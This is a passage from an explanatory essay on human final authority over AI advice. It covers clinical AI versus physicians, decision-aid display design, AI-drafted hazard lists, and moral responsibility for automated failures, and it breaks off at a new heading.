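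Medical evidence follows a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, especially that of junior staff, but that clinicians and AI together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for the human-AI team. Those studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

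### The argument for letting AI decide alone

If people make a better system worse, the obvious remedy is to take away their last word. In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, make this case for the intellectual parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and choosing a treatment. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

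1. AI alone already equals or outperforms doctors at these tasks.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors makes care worse.
4. AI alone will therefore provide the best care in these tasks.

They expect such systems to be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that one of the four authors runs an AI health company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. These financial ties are a reason to check the premises, but the premises should be judged on their evidence.

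There is a good deal of evidence that AI outperforms doctors, and an essay in Medical Economics lists several of the studies. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged Google's AMIE better than other physicians at taking a history. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Newer models have replaced o3, which strengthens the case that AI outperforms doctors.

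However, most of the comparisons took place outside ordinary clinics. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that they measure steps such as choosing a test or naming a disease, and that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, for example, treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His objection also applies to claims that doctors improve on AI, since those also rest largely on scores.

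The premise that doctors make a better AI worse relies on Vaccaro and colleagues' −0.54 and on the 52 clinical studies. Emanuel and colleagues add that people, especially experts, tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Under the formula, human final authority doesn't always make a better AI worse, but avoiding this gets harder as the AI improves. An operator who keeps 99% of good advice and corrects half of the errors improves a system that is 95% accurate, even if the operator alone would be right much less often. The same operator makes a system that is 99% accurate worse.

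### Rare cases, different errors and missing context

A system's average accuracy can hide the cases where it is weak. Medical Economics reports that a few recent studies still found that doctors matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. Suppose an AI diagnoses 900 ordinary patients with 99% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 70% accuracy, and a doctor again keeps 99% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones. The AI alone is right about 961 patients. The total rises to 971 if the doctor reviews everybody, and to 975 if the doctor reviews only the unusual patients, because the doctor no longer overturns correct diagnoses of ordinary patients. This works only if somebody can tell which patients are unusual, and an AI may be most confident about a patient with a rare disease when it has mistaken the disease for a common one.

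Even a skilled reviewer can't catch an AI's mistakes if they make the same ones. Doctors and language models seem to make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when a model did not list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases. This is strong evidence that doctors can add something, but it doesn't show that they should have the last word. The physicians made their diagnoses independently, whereas a doctor who has already seen a confident wrong answer may adopt it. A hospital could collect both opinions and combine them by a fixed rule, giving neither the doctor nor the AI final authority.

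People may also have information that the system lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst handles which case. When an algorithm assigned the cases instead, the share completed on time fell by five percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The work was not safety-critical, but the same mechanism protected some children in Allegheny County, where workers who had heard the call had information the tool lacked. The usual remedy, giving the system the missing information, works for an analyst's years of experience, which an agency can put in a database, but less well for a caller's frightened tone of voice or a smell near a pump.

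Keeping a person involved may be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why anyone should stay involved if they could do better by always following the AI, but it sets aside ethical and legal reasons, such as wanting somebody to be accountable. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is about people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His view concerns what patients are owed, so accuracy figures alone cannot refute it.

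### The loss of human skill

Both sides use the loss of skill as an argument. Emanuel and colleagues point out that doctors who rely on AI get worse at the work, as happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A reviewer who is losing skill corrects fewer errors each year, which strengthens the case for removing the reviewer. But without practice, people can't take over when the system fails, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

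Such failures can be routine. During the Danish trial, the software missed a quarter of Copenhagen's 226,130 emergency calls because it was out of action. Dispatchers could handle those calls without it because recognising a cardiac arrest was still part of their daily work. A service that had left this to software for ten years would not have had staff with that practice.

But people can stay in practice without having the last word on every case. A hospital could let the AI decide most routine cases and have doctors diagnose a random sample before seeing its answer. The doctors would keep up their skills, and the sample would show how often the doctors and the AI were each right on the same patients. To measure *r* and *c*, which depend on what doctors do after seeing the AI's advice, the hospital would also need a sample in which doctors review the AI's answers as usual and somebody later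 establishes the correct diagnosis.

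## What the system shows, and when it shows it

The designer of diagnostic software chooses whether it gives an answer at all, and whether the doctor sees that answer before or after making a diagnosis. Both choices affect how many wrong recommendations people catch, even if the software's accuracy and the person's formal authority stay the same. If the doctor sees the answer first, nobody can be sure what they would have thought without it. Having the doctor diagnose first avoids this problem.

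### Four forms of advice

The assistant in the chemical plant gives the operator a single command, "close the inlet". It could present the same calculation in other forms.

| Form | What the operator sees | What the operator has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | "Close the inlet" | Judge whether the command is right | The operator may never think of the drain |
| Ranked list | "1. Close the inlet. 2. Open the drain. 3. Halve the inflow" | Compare the options | The best action may be missing, and the operator may simply take the first |
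| Critique | The operator enters a plan to open the drain, and the screen shows "Drain too slow: overflow at 03:21" | Make a plan, then reconsider it | The operator needs time to make a plan and may be reluctant to give it up |
| Evidence only | "Level rising, overflow forecast for 03:19, pump pressure normal" | Work out what to do | The operator may choose a worse action than the software would have proposed |

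AI Consult, the tool in Penda's clinics, gives critiques, because it comments on what the clinician has already written.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a simulated collision-avoidance aid for ships, lists four factors that influence how much people depend on an aid: whether it only diagnoses the situation or also advises an action, how reliable it is, how difficult the decision is, and how well people can understand what the aid is doing and why. Most earlier research on these factors used aids that only diagnose, so its results may not apply to aids that also advise an action.

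### Planning a route around a storm

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a planning tool. Thirty airline pilots, ten per version, had to find a way around bad weather in four cases.

- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
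- **Suggestions on request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions:** The computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

In the third case, the software made a poor suggestion. It treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that might have merged. Four of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions chose this route, compared with three of those who could request suggestions and one of those who only sketched. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, concludes that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as another. But with ten pilots in each group, a gap at least that wide would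 arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The pilots' think-aloud comments show that they did not simply obey the computer. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the storm, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near its end, then fell back on the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

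Sketching seems to have made pilots more cautious because it made them look closely at the route. In the first case, they had to choose each leg separately, and at one point the shortest path ran close to the storm. Seeing this on an enlarged map led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten who sketched chose a wider detour. In each of the other two groups, nine of ten took the computer's route, often after viewing it only on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable in that case, but questioning the forecast would have helped in the third case.

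Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots whose software could suggest a route, 19 went north. In the third case, one sketcher flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary. The sketcher who chose the dangerous eastern route found it without help from the computer.

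Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them, which would require the pilot to look at the weather. This would also leave room for legitimate disagreement. In the fourth case, a third of the pilots accepted a slightly longer flight to stay further from an unpredictable storm, and there was no objective way to say who was right. However, pilots might concentrate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The experiment did not test this design.

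### Telling pilots what is happening or what to do

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared giving pilots evidence with giving them commands. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a *status display*, which reported what was happening, and nine had a *command display*, which told them what to do.

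Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

One possible reason is that a status report is easier to check. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two call for roughly opposite responses. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, while one who reads only which way to move the controls must first infer the diagnosis before questioning it.

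Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk fields such as medicine and process control unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No aid is perfectly reliable, so following this strictly would rule out commands entirely. But commands suit TCAS, because pilots have only seconds to respond and the system has to coordinate two crews. A status display is more practical for the plant operator, who has nine minutes and can look at several gauges.

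### Answer first or judgement first

People who see an answer before they make their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. An operator who first reads "close the inlet" will probably look for reasons for or against that one action, while an operator who starts with the gauges has to ask what is wrong and may think of the drain. In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) calls the first approach backward reasoning and the second forward reasoning.

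Designers can use *cognitive forcing*, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 26 nutrition decisions. Zhang describes software that either withholds its recommendation until the person has entered a decision or makes them wait to see it. Such steps can reduce acceptance of wrong advice, but users dislike them, and people tend to remove obstacles they dislike, as many Claude Code users did when they switched off permission prompts.

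One response is to use forcing selectively. Researchers have built systems that estimate whether a person is likely to get a particular decision right, then choose whether to show a recommendation, withhold it or add a forcing step. Early results on simple decisions are promising, but Zhang points out that the estimate may be wrong. A simpler approach is to add the step only when a mistake would be serious. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends this for high-impact actions, along with a field where operators justify the decision in their own words. The article is a perspective piece and does not test the proposal. An operator in a hurry could also type "agreed" in the field without giving a reason.

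Asking for a judgement first takes time. If the plant operator needs two minutes to read the gauges and enter a decision, they have seven minutes left when the recommendation appears. They may also be reluctant to change their first answer, as Penda's clinicians were once they had explained a plan to a patient.

By the accuracy formula, a small rise in rejected good recommendations can cancel the benefit of judging first. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and judging first raises the share of its errors that an operator corrects from 20% to 50%. That fixes 15 more errors in every 1,000 recommendations. But if the operator also rejects 16 more of the 950 good recommendations, fewer than 2% of them, the plant ends up with more wrong decisions overall. An experiment that counts only how often people catch wrong advice cannot detect this.

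A designer could reduce both drawbacks by asking less of the operator. For example, the assistant might ask the operator to enter the vessel's level and the pump pressure before it shows the recommendation. The operator would then have looked at the evidence without committing to a plan. This would be quick to test with planted errors.

### Helping pilots prepare for a diversion

An airline crew has to divert to another airport if, for example, a passenger falls seriously ill or a storm closes the destination. Zhang and colleagues discussed two designs for a diversion aid with eight professional pilots. The pilots explained that the decision starts long before an emergency, because in normal flight they keep track of which airports they could use and always have a backup plan. They said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but also did not want to have to question each of its recommendations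 in an emergency.

The researchers then built four versions of the aid:

- The plain version displayed data about nearby airports, with no AI.
- The recommendation version suggested airports once an emergency began.
- The hint version pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as bad weather, but recommended none of them.
- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

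Thirty-two professional pilots each used one version in three simulated flights. In the third flight, the software rated Hanover as the best airport because it did not account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendation version than with the plain one. Pilots who had received hints were less likely to choose it than those who received only recommendations, even if the software later recommended it.

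However, pilots with either kind of hints still made the error of choosing Hanover more often than those with the plain version, which had no AI. The case for hints therefore depends on their other benefits. Pilots said the hardest part of a diversion was gathering information from many sources, and all of them welcomed hints that drew attention to what mattered. They were divided on recommendations, because some felt they would be less involved in the decision.

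Recommendations alone did not make decisions faster than hints, because pilots spent the time they saved checking the answer. Combining hints with a recommendation did save time in the second flight. Pilots had already made a plan with the help of the hints, and the recommendation confirmed it. But this confirmation was weaker than it may have seemed, because the hints and the recommendation came from the same software and could both miss the same problem.

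Zhang concludes that AI should support the steps leading to a decision and give any recommendation near the end. In the chemical plant, the assistant could show throughout the night how fast the level was changing, whether the drain was available and how much pressure the pump could take. When an alarm came, the operator would already know the options and could use the recommendation as a check. The experiment included only one flight with a misleading rating and about eight pilots per version, so it supports this approach but doesn't show how well it works for other errors.

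### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help people judge a recommendation, but it can also make a wrong one more convincing. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession with the help of an AI suggestion. Some also saw which parts of the text had influenced the suggestion. These explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions when the decision was easy. They helped less as decisions became harder, and in the hardest cases they tended to make people accept more wrong suggestions.

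In easy cases, people usually have some idea of the answer and can tell when the explanation does not fit, but in hard cases they have little to compare it with. A second experiment measured mental effort from electrical activity in the brain while 34 people identified images. People again relied on the AI less appropriately when decisions were hard, and the explanations had no significant effect.

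Practice did not solve the problem in a third experiment, in which 47 people each made 50 decisions with AI suggestions, either in one session or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. As they went on, people in both groups accepted more wrong suggestions and spent less time on each decision.

An explanation is more useful if it makes the recommendation easier to check. Zhang cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice when they made the advice easier to verify. The explanation "This recommendation is based mainly on level sensor 2" describes how the software reached its answer. The plant operator could check the advice more easily with "This is safe only if the pump pressure is normal," because they would know which gauge to look at and that a high reading meant the advice was wrong.

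### Confidence figures and source links

A confidence figure should help people decide where to spend their effort, since low confidence is a reason to check. The evidence is mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used automated advice more accurately when they could see how the automation worked, but not when they saw its confidence. In earlier studies that Zhang reviews, showing a model's uncertainty repeatedly helped people rely on it more appropriately. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians also did better when they saw traffic-light ratings of its advice together with its general accuracy.

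AI systems are often wrong with high confidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the operator has time to check only the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. If those 100 include 40 of the errors, the scores are very useful. If they include only ten, the other 40 errors have higher scores, which give the operator a reason not to check them.

Links to sources can mislead in a similar way. Language models often retrieve documents and cite them, which gives people something to check. Kasneci and Kasneci call it *legitimacy laundering* when a cited document lends authority to a claim it does not support. For example, the assistant might write that the pump can tolerate a closed inlet and link to a manual for a different pump. An operator who notices the link but does not open it may trust the claim more than if there were no link.

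They recommend showing the exact passage and its date, separating the source's statements from the software's inferences, and displaying sources that disagree. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the software should give no answer. With the passage in view, the operator could notice the wrong pump model without opening the manual. But each addition gives the operator more to read, which was also a drawback of the fuller approval screens for AI agents.

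### Hazards missing from the list

Before a company can sell a robot that cares for elderly people, its safety engineers have to list the ways the robot could hurt someone. A language model can draft this list in minutes, and an engineer can then approve it. The engineer can correct or delete anything on the list, but even a clear display will not reveal a hazard that the model left out. For example, the draft may cover motor failures and collisions but omit the risk that a person with dementia will not understand the robot's warnings.

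*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the main example, the AI finds 65% of hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85%. If there are 100 hazards, the AI's draft contains 65 and leaves 35 for the engineer. Siddique assumes that four effects reduce how many of those 35 the engineer adds.

| Effect, added one at a time | Missing hazards the engineer adds | Total on the final list |
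|---|---|---|
| None: the engineer searches as well as when working alone | 30 | 95 |
| The draft's categories narrow the search by 20% | 24 | 89 |
| Checking the draft takes 70% of the engineer's effort | 7 | 72 |
| The engineer drops 30% of the hazards that the AI did not list | 5 | 70 |
| Managers cut the available time by 40% | 3 | 68 |

The final list has 17 fewer hazards than the engineer would have found alone. By far the largest loss comes from the effort spent on checking. An engineer who corrects 65 entries has progress to show, while an hour of searching for new hazards may produce nothing.

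Siddique compares this with three other arrangements. The result is 84% when the AI only formats documents and checks them against standards, 88% when three analysts and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, and 90% when one engineer writes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing. In the last arrangement, the AI's categories cannot narrow the engineer's initial search.

These figures are illustrations, as Siddique acknowledges, because nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering. The model multiplies the effects together, assumes that engineers keep every real hazard in the AI's draft, and does not account for any false ones. It also counts a minor bruise and a fatal fall equally.

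The AI-first example includes a 40% cut in the available time, but the engineer-first example does not. If managers made the same cut there, the formula would give about 67%, nearly the same as AI-first. With full time for both, AI-first would give 70% and engineer-first 90%. Engineer-first therefore does better in the model, provided that the company does not use the AI as a reason to shorten the work.

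The result also depends on what share of hazards the AI finds. Siddique states that the AI-first arrangement matches an engineer working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 84%. Above roughly 91%, AI-first would beat engineer-first, despite the time penalty. A capable enough model could reach that level, but this would be hard to prove because nobody has a complete list of a new robot's hazards, and some will be discovered only when someone gets hurt. Engineers could test the AI on older machines with known accident histories, but a language model's training data may include accounts of those accidents.

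A regulator cannot tell from the finished list whether the engineer spent weeks thinking independently or an afternoon editing the AI's draft. Siddique therefore suggests that safety assessors ask which arrangement produced each analysis and where each hazard came from. A simple way to answer would be to keep the engineer's first list, dated before the AI's draft.

### Routes in a coal mine

Some designers of safety software treat agreement with the AI as a sign of success. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing* (Pollard, 2026) describes a system that suggests routes to drivers of shuttle cars, which carry coal from the mining machine to a conveyor feeder. The driver makes the final decision. After a first round of testing, Pollard added sounds, a way to mark several blocked tunnels and an easier way to give feedback while driving.

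Six testers used both versions in a browser simulation. The share of trips on which they followed the suggested route without deviation rose from 91.8% to 99.3%, and their average time per trip fell from 37.3 to 32.8 seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the same people took part twice. Higher agreement is an improvement only if the suggested routes were right, and Pollard reports no test with a wrong one. The model was trained on artificial examples and does not yet handle unfamiliar situations well, such as complicated blockages, when a driver would most need to reject its advice.

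The system also has an information icon that shows which factors influenced a route. In the published analysis, the main factors were the destination and which car the driver was in. One miner had told Pollard that he would trust AI if it explained why a route was safer, especially if the route avoided congestion. The destination and the driver's car do not explain why a route is safer, because they would be the same whether or not another car was blocking the way.

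### Instructions in a flood

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a system in which a language model replaces general warnings, such as "Flood risk in your area", with instructions for each recipient. In an evaluation that combined a study of 52 people with a trial in one city, the share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the median response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. Lim describes the comparison as text-message alerts in one place and as information dashboards in another, so it is unclear exactly what the new system was compared with.

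Specific instructions can evidently get more people to act, which saves lives when the instructions are right. But Lim does not report whether people noticed when instructions were wrong, and the icing experiment gives reason to worry that they may not. A resident who reads "Leave by Station Road" may follow the instruction into a flooded underpass, whereas "Flood risk in your area" would have left them to choose a way out.

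Residents often cannot check such advice, so the design puts safeguards earlier in the process. City staff must approve citywide sirens and shelter openings. The system can send other messages automatically if the estimated uncertainty and potential harm are low enough, but to at most 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes. If someone at the scene reports that Station Road is under water, staff may still have time to correct the message before it reaches everyone else.

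## Whether the person with the last word is responsible

Suppose the operator in the chemical plant accepts the assistant's advice to close the inlet valve, and this wrecks a pump. The log shows the operator's login beside the word "approved". Most people would say the operator is responsible, but they could mean at least four things.

| Sense of "responsible" | What it means | After the pump breaks |
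|---|---|---|
| Having the task | The decision is this person's job | The operator was on shift, and the job description gave them the decision |
| Being answerable | Others may demand an explanation, and the person owes them one | The operator has to explain why they approved the closure |
| Deserving blame | The person acted badly and has no adequate excuse | This depends on what the operator knew, could have found out and could have done |
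| Being liable in law | A court can punish the person or make them pay | This depends on the law, and the employer may have to pay even if nobody deserves blame |

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. The operator has to answer for the approval, but "the pressure gauge read normal" may be a complete answer, and then they do not deserve blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm in a fairly simple way, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An employer who assigns someone a task in a job description does not thereby make them deserve blame.

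### The argument from the power to refuse

The usual case for holding the operator responsible runs as follows:

1. The operator could have refused the recommendation.
2. Whoever could have refused a recommendation controls the outcome.
3. Whoever controls an outcome is responsible for it.
4. Therefore, the operator is responsible for the outcome.

The argument works well enough in easy cases. The operator deserves blame if they approved the closure without looking at a working gauge that showed dangerous pump pressure, when they had nine minutes to decide and a manager who welcomed questions. The premises become doubtful when the operator lacks one of the conditions for effective authority.

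With twenty seconds to answer, the operator could still have pressed the other key, so the first premise is true in a weak sense. But they would not have had time to work out a reason to press it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have held fire, but with a minute to decide, they would have been risking their own lives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of this kind of role as "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

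Missing information undermines the second premise. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. They could have left the pumps running, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident, and concluded that too much water was flowing. Their choice affected the outcome, but they could not use it to get the outcome they wanted, so they were not in control as Chin and colleagues define it.

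The second premise can also fail when a fully informed operator has no real alternative. The operator can refuse a recommendation, but the outcome may depend on several other actions that the operator doesn't control.

Responsibility is harder to judge when operators are penalized for disagreeing. Suppose an operator suspects that the advice is wrong but approves it because every refusal leads to an unpleasant meeting with the plant manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which counts coercive threats among the things that excuse people. An unpleasant meeting is hardly such a threat. It would be a poor excuse if the operator believed that approving the advice might kill a colleague, but a better one if only a pump was at risk.

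Either way, the manager who created the penalty bears some responsibility. In one thought experiment, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or he will shoot them all. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility back to the captain, who left Jim with only terrible options.

Earlier choices can also count against the operator. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, an operator who skipped the simulator training cannot excuse a bad approval by saying they didn't understand the display. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check, before they start work, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of these people did their part badly, that person may be responsible instead.

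Even when all three premises hold, people may read too much into the conclusion. The third premise is most plausible if "responsible" means answerable, since someone who controlled an outcome should be able to explain what they did. But they do not necessarily deserve blame for it. A surgeon may be in full control of an operation and make the choice any good surgeon would have made, and the patient may still die.

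### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when the operator of a learning machine lacks control over it, the manufacturer may not be responsible either, leaving nobody to hold responsible. Normally, the operating manual describes what a machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described takes on responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted.

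One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The programmers did not choose that behaviour, and the building's owner could not have foreseen it. Matthias thinks responsibility requires control, so he concludes that it would be unjust to hold either the programmers or the owner responsible.

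Giving a person the last word does not close this gap if that person cannot check the system's advice. Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis made by a lung cancer system and take responsibility for it, but he rejects the idea because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. He also argues that an operator cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. In many workplaces today, a person is available to approve the advice but may have no way to check it, in which case their approval only hides the gap.

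The best reply to Matthias is that unpredictability does not excuse someone who knowingly chose to rely on something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin for the result, even though they could not predict it. Similarly, a company that knows its assistant gives wrong advice 5% of the time can be held responsible for selling it, even if it could not have predicted which advice would be wrong.

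Matthias accepts part of this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, and that a society may knowingly adopt a risky technology for its benefits. But he thinks statistics cannot help decide who is responsible for a particular error, because they cannot guarantee that the error will not happen. That seems too strict, since no drug or bridge comes with such a guarantee, and people still hold their makers to account. This leaves a smaller gap, in which someone is answerable for using the system but nobody deserves blame for the particular error. As Matthias notes, societies already deal with accidents of that kind by spreading the cost through insurance and taxes.

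### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to explain how to prevent such gaps. They propose two necessary conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that describes the kind of control people need if they are to be morally responsible for what a system does.

The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates how tracking fails. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A plant assistant could fail in the same way if it learned to recommend closing the inlet whenever the night shift was on duty, because most past overflows happened at night. Its advice would often be right,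 but it would not depend on the danger that the operators care about.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The condition is not met if one person understands only the first and another only the second. For example, the assistant's programmers may know that it handles pump pressure badly but assume that the operator is responsible for every decision. The operator may accept that responsibility but believe that the assistant has already considered the pump. If nobody else understands both, there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well and one of them makes the final decision.

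Under this account, having a person in the loop is neither sufficient nor always necessary for control. An automated vehicle that cannot drive safely around cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. People also remain in control of a system when they use it for bad ends. For example, a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is plainly to blame for the result.

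The account is less helpful for deciding how much responsibility belongs to the person with the last word. The tracing condition requires only one suitably informed person anywhere in the chain, so it is met if the software company's chief engineer understands both the assistant's limits and their own accountability, even if the night operator understands neither. People can also disagree about which reasons count as "relevant", as the two philosophers acknowledge. A plant owner may want the assistant to avoid shutdowns, while the people living next door want it to avoid leaks.

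### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Elish examines who gets blamed in practice. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times attributed it "primarily" to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but a filter had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had decided not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. The managers, the control room's designers and the regulators had all helped create the situation in which the operators made their mistakes.

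Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, but not yet on this aircraft.

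Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, so only the pilot can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and its "final authority".

But Elish accepts that the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react, and they had enough height to recover. The idea of a moral crumple zone provides no measure of how much blame was fair, so it cannot by itself show that they took too much. Blame does not always fall on the operator, either. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators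 had already spent months on it before the press took notice. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, when the operator's actions are easier to see than the designer's.

Rules can have the same effect before any accident happens. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies assume, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the policy makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts accountability from the agency's leaders to its frontline staff. For example, a city might buy an unreliable tool for assessing families because a caseworker will review every score. When a bad score harms a family, the city can blame the caseworker.

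Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm, put it through public review and obtain democratic approval before adopting it. People with the power to reject the tool would decide the main question, whether to use it at all. But this would not replace frontline review. Hotline workers partly made up for a software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool that a public review beforehand might well have missed.

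### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Moving blame away from operators also has risks. If many people each contributed a little to an accident, each can blame someone else, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the *problem of many hands*. An operator who expects the company to take the blame may also check less carefully, which would fit the results of the flight-task experiments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find someone to blame afterwards.

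These are good reasons for keeping the operator answerable, but they don't require the operator to take all the blame. Responsibility is not a fixed amount that shrinks for one person as it grows for another. In the plant, each party could answer for a different part of the decision:

- The operator answers for looking at the pump pressure when there is time to do so, and for acting on what it shows.
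- The designer answers for putting the pressure on the screen and for asking early enough that a refusal can make a difference.
- The plant manager answers for staffing, training and what happens to people who refuse.
- The company answers for having chosen the assistant, and pays for the damage.

Professionals disagree about how much responsibility manufacturers should share. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

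The designer's responsibility comes first because the operator's depends on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if users have a duty to check a system, its designers have a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult. A company can test whether it has met that duty by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator. If nine out of ten trained operators catch them, an operator who later approves a similar one should have to explain why. If hardly any do, the fault lies mainly in the design. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command, so unusual carelessness can't explain all of those approvals.

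### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

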